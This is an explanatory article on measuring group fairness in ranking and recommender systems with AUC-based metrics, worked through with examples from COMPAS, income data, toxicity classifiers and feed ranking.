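A gap in AUC between groups can be due to chance if it is small relative to its standard error. In Kallus and Zhou's results on credit records for 1,000 people, the cross-group AUC was 0.708 for younger applicants and 0.802 for older ones, with standard errors of 0.048 and 0.031. The gap of 0.094 is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be chance. On income records for 30,162 people, the gap between Black and white people was smaller, at 0.079, but more than seven times its standard error.

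### Unrated items as negatives

Researchers without a live recommender have to build their pairs from existing data. Raj and Ekstrand's *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* used data from GoodReads, a book-rating site, and held back five books for each of 5,000 users as positives. For each positive, it sampled 10,000 books that the user had not rated and counted them as negatives.

An unrated book may be one that the user has never heard of but would enjoy. If a good ranker puts it above the held-back book, the pair counts as an error. Raj and Ekstrand call treating items of unknown relevance as irrelevant "straightforward but biased". The bias can also differ between groups. If readers have found fewer of the good books by women, more of those books are wrongly treated as negatives. This adds false errors to pairs where the rated book is by a man, which can hide a disadvantage for women.

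A random sample of the catalogue gives an unbiased estimate of the AUC over the whole catalogue. Krichene (2020) showed in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* that ranking metrics computed on a small random set of items can put two recommenders in the wrong order, even on average. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) notes that the AUC is an exception.

But that is a different quantity from the AUC over a candidate set. *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (2021) explains that most items in a catalogue are easy to tell apart from anything the user wants. Suppose retrieval passes on 500 items from a catalogue of a million, and the ranker would score all the others below those 500. If clicked items from group 0 outrank 70% of the candidates and those from group 1 outrank 30%, the gap among the candidates is 0.40. Over the whole catalogue, they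 outrank 99.985% and 99.965% of items, and the gap is 0.0002, so such a test can miss a serious problem in the list that users see.

### Pairs that drop out

A pair in the randomised experiment is useful only if the user clicks exactly one of the two items, because otherwise we can't tell which one the user prefers. If a user clicks each item with a probability of 5%, independently of the other, about 90% of pairs get no click and 0.25% get two, which leaves 9.5% usable.

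The people who click are not a random sample of users. If frequent users click one item of the pair in 10% of their queries and casual users do so in 2%, frequent users supply five times as many pairs for the same number of queries. The metrics then mostly describe how the ranker orders items for frequent users. This also affects comparisons between item groups with different audiences, and can produce the Simpson's paradox described earlier.

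Clicks also depend on what the user sees before clicking. Radlinski and Joachims warn that a less relevant document with a misleadingly attractive summary can get more clicks, and they suggest also considering how long people stay. The engagement buckets do this for the clicked item, but they don't help an item that users didn't click because its summary was dull.

### From the ranker's components back to retrieval

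Scoring the same recorded pairs with each of the ranker's predictions separately can help engineers find where a gap comes from. Wang, Thain and colleagues (2019) did this in *Practical Compositional Fairness* for a production recommender that multiplied a click prediction by two predictions of user satisfaction. The inter-group gap was 0.155 for the merged score, and 0.102, 0.178 and 0.108 for the three predictions. They then simulated a repair by adjusting each prediction until the margins had the same distribution in both kinds of inter-group pair. Repairing one prediction left a gap of 0.074 to 0.121 in the merged score, while repairing all three left 0.022.

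Multiplying fair predictions can produce an unfair score. In an example from the same paper, two clicked items from group A get scores of 1 and 4 from one component and 4 and 1 from the other. Two unclicked items from group B get 2 and 3, then 3 and 2. Each component correctly orders half of the pairs that match a clicked A item with an unclicked B item, and half of the pairs where the clicked item is from B. But the products are 4 for both clicked A items and 6 for both unclicked B items, so the merged score gets every pair of the first kind wrong and still gets half of the second kind right.

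No test on these pairs can detect a fault in the retrieval stage. Suppose a user would like ten items from each group, but retrieval finds eight from group 0 and only two from group 1. Even if the ranker orders these candidates fairly, with the same accuracy in all four cells, group 1 has already lost eight of its ten chances. If the two items retrieved from group 1 are exceptionally popular, A(1,0) may even be higher than A(0,1). Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that they assume retrieval is "in some sense" fair, and call for research on how its biases affect the final list.

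Retrieval also determines which items the experiment samples most. *Random Isn't Always Fair* (Bower, Lum et al., 2022), a paper from Twitter, gives a toy example with ten users and four candidates for each. Ten producers supply the candidates, and one producer, J, has a candidate in every user's set. If each user sees only the top-ranked candidate, every producer gets one view. If the system picks a candidate at random, J gets 2.5 views on average. In a randomised-pair experiment, J would appear in half of all pairs. Such oversampling can happen in practice when a system fills short candidate sets with popular items that have little to do with the user. If most of these items come from group 0, many of the comparisons behind A(1,0) are easy, and A(1,0) is higher than it would be against more relevant items.

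Wang and Joachims (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, warn that the retrieval stage may pass on an "irrecoverably unfair" set of items, for example one with too few relevant products from small businesses for any ranker to treat them fairly. For each group, their method sets a target number of relevant items and retrieves the t items with the highest scores. To choose t, it uses bias-corrected click data to compute a lower confidence bound on how many of those items are relevant, and picks a value for which the bound reaches the target. If a group has little data or poor predictions, the bound is low and the method retrieves more of its items. The extra items take time to rank, which gives the platform a reason to collect better data on that group.

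The experiment could also expose missing items by drawing some of its pairs from outside the candidate set, much as Radlinski and Joachims suggest occasionally inserting random documents into search results. In a catalogue of millions, though, users would ignore almost all of these items, so the experiment would need far more queries to record the same number of clicks.

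## How score distributions and click rates produce the gaps

Once retrieval has fixed the candidate set, the four cells depend only on the scores that the ranker gives to each group's clicked and unclicked items. Kallus and Zhou work out the case where these scores follow normal distributions (bell curves). Let c(g) be the mean score of clicked items in group g, with standard deviation s(g), and let u(h) be the mean score of unclicked items in group h, with standard deviation t(h). Then

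A(g,h) = Φ( (c(g) − u(h)) / √(s(g)² + t(h)²) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. The formula comes from the margin, the clicked item's score minus the unclicked item's. The difference of two independent normal variables is also normal. Its mean is the difference of the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The ranker orders the pair correctly when the margin is above zero.

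### Separation and level

Suppose all the standard deviations are 1. In group 0, clicked items have a mean score of 1 and unclicked items a mean of 0. In group 1, the means are 0.5 and −0.5.

| | Unclicked item from group 0 | Unclicked item from group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Clicked item from group 0** | mean margin 1.0, AUC 0.76 | mean margin 1.5, AUC 0.86 |
| **Clicked item from group 1** | mean margin 0.5, AUC 0.64 | mean margin 1.0, AUC 0.76 |

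The ranker separates wanted from unwanted items equally well in both groups, so their intra-group AUCs are the same. But group 1's scores are all half a point too low relative to the other group's, which gives an inter-group gap of 0.22. As in the earlier example, the overall AUC does not reveal this gap. It is 0.754 when the groups are the same size.

Adding 0.5 to every group 1 score brings all four AUCs to 0.76. The intra-group AUCs do not change, because both items in each pair gain the same amount. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) points out more generally that applying one increasing function to all scores cannot change the pooled order, but applying a different increasing function to each group can.

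With equal standard deviations, each intra-group AUC depends on the difference c(g) − u(g), and the inter-group gap favors the group with the higher sum c(g) + u(g). One gap can therefore be zero while the other is large.

Unequal spread can also cause an inter-group gap. Suppose clicked items have a mean of 1 and unclicked items a mean of 0 in both groups. In group 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 for clicked items and 1.5 for unclicked items. In group 1, these are reversed. Both intra-group AUCs are 0.74, but A(0,1) is 0.92 and A(1,0) is 0.68. Adding 0.5 to group 1's scores again closes the gap, with both cells at 0.76, but the overall AUC for groups of equal size falls from 0.769 to 0.748. In the earlier example, the same repair raised the overall AUC, so the gap alone isn't enough to predict whether the repair will raise or lower it.

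### The COMPAS audit

ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of reoffending. Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of Black and 23% of white defendants scored 5 or more. Among those who did, 28% of Black and 48% of white defendants scored below 5.

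The company, then called Northpointe, defended the score as similarly accurate within each race, and ProPublica's own figures support this. The score ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly among Black defendants and 62.5% among white defendants. Of those with scores of 5 or more, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. ProPublica replied that the score looks different from the perspective of the people it misclassified.

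Kallus and Zhou's audit added the cross-group comparison, which neither side had made. They fitted a logistic regression with 402 variables, including age and prior arrests, to 70% of the records of 6,167 defendants, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this for 50 random splits. They considered COMPAS's ten-point scores too coarse to use, so their results instead describe a score learned from the same data.

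In this audit, a positive is a person who did *not* reoffend, and a high score means low risk. A high rank is therefore good for the person, as it is for a post in a feed.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reoffender outranks a reoffender of the same race | 0.737 | 0.701 |
| Non-reoffender outranks a reoffender of the other race | 0.604 | 0.813 |
| Non-reoffender outranks a reoffender of either race | 0.698 | 0.781 |
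| Reoffender ranks below a non-reoffender of either race | 0.766 | 0.641 |

If reoffending were the positive label and high scores meant high risk, the two cross-group figures would swap, and 0.813 would be the probability that a Black reoffender gets a higher risk score than a white non-reoffender. Black defendants would then have the higher cross-group figure but still be at a disadvantage, because a high rank would be harmful.

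The cross-group gap of 0.21 is about ten times the standard error of either figure. The last two rows show a racial gap of 0.083 for non-reoffenders and 0.125 for reoffenders. Kallus and Zhou read this as a sign that the model scores white reoffenders too low. Fifteen white reoffenders ranked above nearly all the Black non-reoffenders. An algorithm that optimises the ranking directly produced a similar gap (0.599 against 0.827), so logistic regression is not the cause.

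The normal formula with equal standard deviations also fits the four cells almost exactly. Under that assumption, Black defendants' scores are about 0.44 standard deviations below those of white defendants with the same outcome, averaged over the two outcomes. This is close to the 0.5 shift in the invented example.

ProPublica's error rates depended on a cut-off of 5, and the cross-group AUC shows a similar disadvantage without a cut-off. But both measures group people by whether they reoffended and then compare their scores. Neither is evidence against the company's other defence, that defendants with the same score reoffend at similar rates, and Kallus and Zhou's score was also calibrated by group.

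Kallus and Zhou describe their negatives as violent reoffenders, but their label may cover all new offences, because their sample is almost the same size as ProPublica's sample for reoffending of any kind (6,172 people) and much larger than its sample for violent reoffending (4,020). *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also reports a processing error that raises the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, which are computed separately for non-reoffenders and reoffenders. The AUCs should also change little, since they compare reoffenders with non-reoffenders and do not depend on how many there are of each.

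The gap also appears outside criminal justice. Kallus and Zhou also tested the "Adult" income data, where the task is to predict who earns over $50,000. The within-group AUCs were 0.923 for Black people and 0.898 for white people. A Black high earner outranked a white low earner in 86.5% of pairs, while a white high earner outranked a Black low earner in 94.4%. A lender who used such a score could put poor white applicants ahead of rich Black ones. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) also found gaps with a linear model, with cross-group AUCs of 0.935 and 0.829 for Adult and 0.790 and 0.578 for COMPAS.

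### Why calibration and equal squared error are not enough

A group's scores may be low because the ranker undervalues its items, or because users click them less often. In the second case, a calibrated model has to give them lower scores on average, since its average prediction for a group equals the group's click rate. Outcome rates also differ between groups in the COMPAS data, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in ProPublica's file reoffended.

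Beutel and colleagues prove two lemmas about these gaps for a ranker that orders items only by predicted click probability. Suppose users click 6% of the items in group 0 and 4% of those in group 1, and the model predicts 0.06 for every item in group 0 and 0.04 for every item in group 1. The model is calibrated for each group, but every group 0 item outranks every group 1 item, so the inter-group AUCs are 1 for A(0,1) and 0 for A(1,0). Within each group all the items tie, so both intra-group AUCs are 0.5.

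The second lemma uses the same model to show that equal squared error is not enough either. If a model predicts a group's click rate r for every item, its mean squared error is

r(1 − r)² + (1 − r)r² = r(1 − r)

With click rates of 0.7 and 0.3, the error is 0.21 for both groups, and the inter-group accuracies are again 1 and 0. Click rates of 70% are rare in a feed, but realistic rates can give the same result if the model overpredicts for one group and underpredicts for the other. Suppose users click 5% of the items in both groups and the model predicts 0.07 for group 0 and 0.03 for group 1. The squared error is 0.0479 for each group, because squaring removes the sign of the error. Kallus and Zhou's COMPAS audit is an example from real data, with mean squared errors of 0.208 for Black defendants and 0.210 for white defendants alongside the gap of 0.21 in cross-group AUC.

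A model that knows only group averages is an extreme case, and one might hope that a useful ranker would escape the problem. It need not. Suppose a ranker predicts these click probabilities, and all of them are correct:

| | Better half of the items | Other half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Group 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The intra-group AUCs are 0.66 and 0.64, so the ranker is about equally good within each group. But the inter-group AUCs differ widely, with A(0,1) at 0.88 and A(1,0) at 0.42. Three quarters of the clicks on group 1 go to its better items, which outrank only the weaker half of group 0. That half contains 56% of group 0's unclicked items, so a clicked item from group 1 outranks an unclicked item from group 0 with probability 0.75 · 0.56 = 0.42. A user who wants an item from group 1 will usually find an unwanted item from group 0 above it,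 although no prediction is wrong.

This is related to a well-known conflict in classification. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarises several proofs that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible when groups have different rates of positive outcomes, or *base rates*. Inter-group fairness is a looser condition, and a calibrated ranker can sometimes meet it. For example, if a calibrated model predicts 0.2 for every item in group 0, and in group 1 predicts 1 for the tenth of items the user will click and 0 for the rest, both inter-group accuracies are 1. Different click rates therefore make a gap likely but not inevitable. Calibration does not generally conflict with intra-group fairness. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) shows that a score can be calibrated by group and have equal AUCs within the groups, but that it can still produce a potentially unfair ranking.

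### Is a calibrated ranker's gap unfair?

One argument against calling the inter-group gap unfair is that removing it lowers the click rate. Suppose we draw one random item from each group in the example above. The calibrated ranker puts the item with the higher click probability first, and the user clicks it 21% of the time. Doubling group 1's scores nearly closes the gap, with accuracies of 0.64 and 0.66, but the user then clicks the top item only 19% of the time. To narrow the gap, the ranker has to use group membership to place some items above others that the user is more likely to want.

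In a similar argument from philosophy, *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates to measure fairness in classification, since they conflict with calibration whenever base rates differ. Calibrated scores are also appealing because, once we know the score, a person's group gives no further information about the outcome, as *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains.

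LinkedIn has adopted this view for the people and posts it ranks. Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, make predictive parity the default, meaning that members with the same score should have the same rate of good outcomes whatever their group. They call this a "conscious choice" and admit that it may only preserve the status quo and can even harm underrepresented members. LinkedIn addresses unequal outcomes separately, through product changes. For example, it can tell recruiters that women are underrepresented in their search results.

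Kallus and Zhou caution against reading too much into their metric. A cross-group AUC gives the same weight to a random Black non-reoffender as to a random white one, however common each is. Treating a gap as unfair when base rates differ therefore requires the moral assumption, which the data can't establish, that these two people should face similar risks of being misranked.

Calibration, however, is a weak requirement. Kallus and Zhou cite a proof that it is a by-product of ordinary training. The model in the first lemma is calibrated even though it ignores all differences between group 1 items. A writer's post that 10% of users would click gets a score of 0.04 because other posts in the same group are less popular.

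*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) disputes the common claim that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. It connects this claim to the reference class problem, which is that a person's probability depends on the group in which we count them. For example, if the model had averaged over topics instead of demographic groups, it might have given the writer's post a score of 0.08, and that prediction could also have been calibrated.

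When a model has less data on one group, its ranking can shut that group out even if base rates are equal. Rastogi and Joachims (2023), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, imagine a college with 500 places and 12,000 applicants. The model has good data on the 10,000 majority applicants and gives 1,000 of them a 0.9 chance of being qualified and the rest a 0.01 chance. It has little data on the 2,000 minority applicants and gives each a 0.1 chance. The predictions are calibrated, and about 10% of each group are qualified. Staff who read applications in order of score would fill the class from the 1,000 top-scoring majority applicants and never read the applications of the 200 qualified minority applicants.

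Rastogi and Joachims call this clearly unfair, with good reason. But the inter-group AUC would not reveal it, because by that measure the minority is ahead. A qualified minority applicant outranks 99% of the unqualified majority applicants, nearly all of whom have a score of 0.01, while a qualified majority applicant outranks an unqualified minority applicant only 91% of the time. The intra-group AUCs, 0.95 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority, do show that the model has much less information about the minority. The example is therefore a good argument against relying on calibration, but it does not support equalising inter-group AUC.

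A narrower test can at least separate undervalued items from less popular ones. *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness* (Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues, 2023) compares two items with almost the same score in the same user's list, one from the group in question and one from outside it. If the group's items regularly do better, the ranker is scoring them too low by its own standard, and moving them up would help users too. Beutel and colleagues' metric, by contrast, also counts errors between items with very different scores.

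Korevaar and colleagues tried the test on film ratings. Documentaries received ratings 0.278 higher, on average, than films of other genres with nearly the same score. Raising every documentary's score by a third of a standard deviation cut the difference to 0.006. Calibrating the scores by genre left a difference of 0.066, since scores can be right on average for a genre across all users and still be wrong in individual lists. They leave the wider dispute open, but both sides can agree that the ranker should raise a group's scores if near-ties show that it undervalues the group. If near-ties don't show this and an inter-group gap remains, the platform has to decide how many clicks it will give up so that wanted items from a less popular group rank higher.

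Kallus and Zhou doubt that adjusting scores is appropriate when they support human decisions. Equalising the cross-group AUCs in the COMPAS data lowered the overall AUC from 0.743 to 0.730 and required a different transformation for each race. This objection is weaker for a feed, because nobody reads its merged score as a probability, as a judge may read a risk score. An engineer can also change the merged score while leaving the click predictions calibrated. The adjustment still makes the ranking worse for users, though a better model can reduce that loss. If the ranker put every clicked item above every unclicked one, all four cells would be 1 whatever the groups' click rates.

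## What a comparison of AUCs cannot see

The four cells are AUCs between the clicked and unclicked items of two groups. Other fairness tests combine the same scores differently, and some of these combinations hide a bias by averaging it with something harmless. Even well-chosen AUCs don't isolate what happens at the top of the list, which is all a user sees, because an AUC covers the whole list.

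### Pinned AUC and the metrics that replaced it

Dixon and colleagues originally measured bias in toxicity models with the *pinned AUC*. For comments that mention gay people, for example, an engineer takes a sample of those comments, adds an equally large random sample of all comments, and computes one ordinary AUC on the mixture. The positives are toxic comments, so a high score from the model is bad for the writer.

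Let group 1 be the comments that mention the identity and group 0 the background. If group 1 is a small part of the data, the second sample is nearly all background, and

pinned AUC = w₀₀ · A(0,0) + w₁₁ · A(1,1) + w₁₀ · A(1,0) + w₀₁ · A(0,1)

Each weight is the share of toxic–harmless pairs that fall into that cell. If the two samples contain the same proportion of toxic comments, every weight is 1/4. Otherwise the weights change, and so does the metric, even though the model is the same.

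*Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this on 77,000 artificial comments, half of them toxic. When half of the harmless comments containing the word "gay" were deleted, the pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, as if the model had become less biased. It rose because the deletion cut the weight of A(0,1), where the model was weakest, from 0.25 to 0.17. A(0,1) was only 0.57 because harmless comments containing "gay" often scored above toxic background comments.

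Real data can be more lopsided. Of the 1.8 million comments that Borkan and colleagues collected, 8% were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned homosexual people. With these proportions, A(0,1) would get less than a tenth of the weight in the pinned AUC, although it is the cell that shows whether harmless comments score too high.

They therefore report separate AUCs for each identity group:

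| Metric | Positives from | Negatives from | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | subgroup | subgroup | A(1,1) |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | background | subgroup | A(0,1) |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | subgroup | background | A(1,0) |

For "gay", the three values were 0.98, 0.57 and 1.00. The model could separate toxic from harmless comments within the group, but it scored the whole group too high. A later version of the model raised the 0.57 to 0.84.

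They also compare the two groups' positives with each other, which none of the cells does. The *average equality gap* for positives is 1/2 minus the probability that a random positive from the background outscores a random positive from the subgroup. It is zero if neither group's positives tend to score higher, and ±0.5 if one group's positives always outscore the other's. In one simulated case where the subgroup's scores were slightly too high, the three AUCs were all 0.99 or 1.00, but the gap was 0.42 because the subgroup's positives nearly always outscored those of the background.

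The same thing can happen in a feed. Suppose a user wants ten of the candidates, five from each group, and the ranker puts all ten above everything else. All four AUCs are then 1. But if the five from group 0 come first and the screen fits only five, the user sees nothing from group 1. The randomised-pair experiment is little help here, because it discards any pair in which the user clicks both items.

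### Five elementary comparisons

Vogel and colleagues showed that every AUC-based fairness constraint requires two AUCs to be equal. Two groups have four score distributions, one for the clicked items and one for the unclicked items of each group. Each AUC compares a draw from one of these distributions, or from a mixture of several, with a draw from another.

Some equations of this kind are not fairness constraints. Suppose an engineer requires A(1,0) to equal the probability that a clicked item from group 0 outranks a random item from group 0, clicked or not. If the groups have identical score distributions, an AUC of 0.80 and a click rate of 10%, A(1,0) is 0.80 and the other probability is 0.77. The equation fails even though the ranker treats the groups alike, and satisfying it would require ranking group 1 lower.

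Vogel and colleagues admit only equations that hold automatically whenever the two groups have identical distributions. A short calculation gives the condition for this. Let A be the AUC that both groups share. Draw one item from a mixture in which a share b of the items are unclicked, and a rival from a mixture in which a share a are unclicked. The first item outranks the rival with probability

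1/2 + (a − b)(A − 1/2)

An ordinary AUC has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives A. The two sides of an equation agree for every value of A only if a − b is the same on both sides. In the engineer's equation, a − b is 1 on the left and 0.9 on the right.

Their theorem states that the equations which pass this test are exactly those that one can write as a weighted sum of five differences, set to zero:

- C₁ = P(unclicked item of group 1 outranks unclicked item of group 0) − 1/2
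- C₂ = 1/2 − P(clicked item of group 1 outranks clicked item of group 0)
- C₃ = A(0,0) − A(1,0)
- C₄ = A(1,0) − A(0,1)
- C₅ = A(0,1) − A(1,1)

The familiar criteria then take these forms, where n₀ and n₁ are the two groups' shares of the unclicked items, and p₀ and p₁ their shares of the clicked ones:

| Criterion | Condition |
|---|---|
| Inter-group: A(0,1) = A(1,0) | C₄ = 0 |
| Intra-group: A(0,0) = A(1,1) | C₃ + C₄ + C₅ = 0 |
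| Equal accuracy by the clicked item's group | n₀C₃ + n₁C₅ = 0 |
| Equal accuracy by the unclicked item's group | p₀C₃ + C₄ + p₁C₅ = 0 |
| All four cells equal | C₃ = C₄ = C₅ = 0 |
| Zero average equality gap for positives | C₂ = 0 |

The intra-group criterion can hold because C₃, C₄ and C₅ cancel, not because each is zero. In Kallus and Zhou's COMPAS audit, a positive is a person who did not reoffend, and a high score means low risk. With white defendants as group 0 and Black defendants as group 1, C₃ is 0.701 − 0.604 = 0.097, C₄ is 0.604 − 0.813 = −0.209 and C₅ is 0.813 − 0.737 = 0.076. They add up to −0.036, so the intra-group criterion nearly holds while the inter-group criterion fails badly. Even four equal cells do not guarantee equal treatment of two wanted items, since none of the conditions on the cells involves C₁ or C₂.

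The theorem also helps screen new metrics. *Stochastic Methods for AUC Optimization subject to AUC-based Fairness Constraints* defines a fairness metric as the difference between any two AUCs on any four subsets of the data. That definition is broad enough to include the engineer's equation.

### Equal areas under different curves

Two ROC curves with different shapes can have the same AUC. This is Vogel and colleagues' main objection, and it applies to every criterion in the table.

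Their example is a bank that lends to anyone whose score exceeds a threshold. Applicants who will not repay have the same distribution of scores in both groups. Among those who will repay, group 0's scores are mostly above 0.8 with a few very low ones, while group 1's are spread fairly evenly between 0.6 and 1. A creditworthy applicant from either group has the same chance of outranking one who will not repay, so the AUCs are equal. But a cautious bank that set its threshold at 0.85 would reject 30% of the creditworthy applicants in group 0 and 60% of those in group 1.

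If two continuous curves have equal areas, they must meet somewhere, because a curve that was higher everywhere would have a larger area. So some threshold treats the groups equally, but the AUCs don't determine which one. In the example it is 0.72, where the bank rejects 20% of creditworthy applicants in each group. At that threshold it also accepts about a quarter of the people who will not repay, which it may not be able to afford.

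### Matching the curves at chosen points

Vogel and colleagues propose comparing the groups at the thresholds where decisions happen. For a given α, they find the score that a share α of group 0's positives exceed. If the positives of both groups have the same score distribution, a share α of group 1's positives exceed it too. The deviation at α is the actual share in group 1 minus α, and the same calculation works for negatives. If both deviations were zero for every α, the groups would have identical score distributions within each class, and every criterion in the table would hold. Requiring this is usually too strict because it can ruin the ranking, so their training method penalises the deviation only at a few chosen values of α.

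Between two neighbouring points, the deviation cannot exceed

ε + (B + b)/(2b) · d

where ε is the largest deviation at the points, d is the distance between them, and b and B are the lowest and highest densities of the scores. This is a loose guarantee. The factor in front of d is at least 1, so with points an eighth apart it still allows a deviation of 0.125 in between.

They trained small neural networks on four public datasets. German covers credit risk and Adult covers income, and both compare men with women. COMPAS covers reoffending and compares African-American defendants with everyone else. Bank covers customers' responses to a marketing campaign and compares people aged 25 to 60 with everyone else. They trained one version of each model with no constraint, one with an AUC constraint, and one with penalties at α = 1/8 and α = 1/4 for both positives and negatives. For Adult and Bank,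 the AUC constraint was the inter-group criterion. For German it was equal accuracy by the positive's group, and for COMPAS it was equal accuracy by the negative's group.

| | German | Adult | COMPAS | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall AUC** | | | | |
| No constraint | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| AUC constraint | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Matched points | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| **Gap between the two AUCs** | | | | |
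| No constraint | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| AUC constraint | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Matched points | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| **Largest deviation at the four matched points** | | | | |
| No constraint | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| AUC constraint | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Matched points | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

The Adult dataset best illustrates the objection. The inter-group constraint almost closed the AUC gap, but women with high incomes then scored above men with high incomes overall, and men with low incomes scored above women with low incomes. These two shifts offset each other in both inter-group AUCs. Matching the points removed most of the remaining deviation and lowered overall AUC by another 0.02.

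On COMPAS, the AUC constraint alone accounted for nearly all the improvement, so the objection made little practical difference there. The German test set has only 300 people, too few to separate the two methods. In the Bank figures, the AUC constraint doubled the largest deviation, from 0.18 to 0.37, but this is hard to reconcile with Vogel and colleagues' description of that model, in which the constraint roughly equalised the scores of the positives.

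*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) applies the same idea to models that predict a number, such as a crime rate. It requires the same share of each group's predictions to fall above a few thresholds, or within a chosen range, instead of requiring identical distributions. On data about crime in US communities, this narrowed group differences near the thresholds and typically reduced accuracy less than matching the whole distributions did.

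### From a threshold to the top of a feed

A feed has no fixed threshold, but it has a cut after the last item the user sees, and groups with equal AUCs can differ in how often their items make that cut. In an invented example, each list has 101 candidates, of which the user wants one. The other 100 are half from each group and evenly mixed down the list. When the wanted item is from group 0, the ranker puts it first half of the time and 61st the other half. When it is from group 1, it is always 31st. The intra-group and inter-group AUCs, averaged over lists, are all 0.7, but a user who sees only the first 30 items sees the wanted item half of the time when it is from group 0 and never when it is from group 1.

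An item in first place outranks all 100 others and one in 61st place outranks 40, for an average of 70%. An item in 31st place also outranks 70%. All four cells are therefore 0.70, and the ranker meets the strictest of the pairwise criteria. What users see depends on how far they scroll:

| Items the user looks at | Wanted items seen, group 0 | Wanted items seen, group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 50% | 0% |
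| First 40 | 50% | 100% |
| First 70 | 100% | 100% |

The objection is stronger here than in lending because the cutoff is usually much nearer the top. If a user sees ten of 500 candidates, an item is shown only if fewer than ten others, or less than 2% of them, rank above it. Nearly all of the AUC comes from the rest of the ROC curve, which covers positions the user never sees. Moving a wanted item from 300th place to 200th raises its pairwise accuracy by 0.20 but leaves it off the screen, while moving it from 20th to 5th adds only 0.03 and lets the user see it.

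A ranker whose AUCs are all equal may still be unfair at the top of the list, and one with an inter-group gap may treat the groups alike in the first ten places and differently only further down. But a test at a single cutoff K is not enough for a feed, because some users scroll much further than others and the test can miss unfairness just below K. Position-weighted measures handle this by giving each place its own weight.

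*FairPOT* restricts the inter-group cells to pairs in which both items score in the top fraction of the data. It is motivated by screening for a disease that affects 3% of patients, where doctors might examine the 10% of patients with the highest scores. But the restricted cells leave out wanted items that never reach the top fraction. If only 1% of group 1's wanted items get there, but those few rank first, A(1,0) is 1. A recommender would also have to sample many pairs to get a few usable ones, since only about 360 of a million pairs drawn at random from sets of 500 candidates have both items in the top ten.

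An easier way to adapt Vogel and colleagues' remedy to a recommender is to have the ranker score the whole candidate set whenever a user in the randomised experiment clicks an item, and record the rank it would have given that item. The share of each group's clicked items that rank in the top 5, 10 or 20 then estimates the group's true positive rate at that cutoff. This method uses every click, but the platform has to store the candidate sets.

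Research on education software often uses another alternative, the *absolute between-ROC area* (ABROCA), which adds up the vertical distance between two groups' ROC curves. *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (2022) explains that ABROCA uses the absolute difference because the curves may cross. In the feed example, the curves are half a unit apart over 60% of their range, so the ABROCA is 0.30 even though the AUCs are equal.

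In a recommender, ABROCA misses a shift that places one whole group below the other because, like intra-group AUC, it compares each group's own curve. It is also hard to test for significance because, according to *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024), its sampling distribution is largely unknown, unlike that of a difference between AUCs. Chance differences between the curves can only add to the total, so two groups with identical true curves will show a positive ABROCA in any finite sample. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) notes that researchers nevertheless use it in significance tests to compare models.

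### Should the AUCs be equal at all?

Besides the objections above to treating equal AUCs as proof of fairness, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that unequal AUCs do not prove unfairness. Even a model that predicts as well as the data allow, trained on a representative sample, will generally perform differently across groups because the data are distributed differently in each group.

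AUCs can differ between groups even when both groups have the same average click rate and the ranker scores every item by its true click probability. Suppose half of group 0's items have a click probability of 0.20 and the other half 0.02, while group 1's items are split between 0.12 and 0.10, so both groups average 11%. The intra-group AUC is then 0.73 for group 0 and only 0.53 for group 1, because group 1's items are all about equally appealing, and no ranker could do better with the same information. The inter-group AUCs are also unequal, with A(0,1) at 0.91 and A(1,0) at 0.55.

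Pfohl and colleagues suggest checking how much of a gap comes from differences in the groups' mix of characteristics. They reweight the whole population so that its mix matches that of one group, then compare the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the group. If the two agree, the mix explains the gap. In US census data, the mix explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted who earns over $50,000 than when it predicted who has public health insurance. In the insurance task, giving the model each person's race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the same characteristics were related to coverage differently in different groups.

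Passing the check is not enough to excuse a ranker, because a badly trained model can also pass. If the characteristics predict clicks in the same way for both groups, any model that ignores group membership will perform equally well on both matched populations, even if it is a poor model. An engineer would also need to show that more data or better features for group 1 do not raise that group's AUC.

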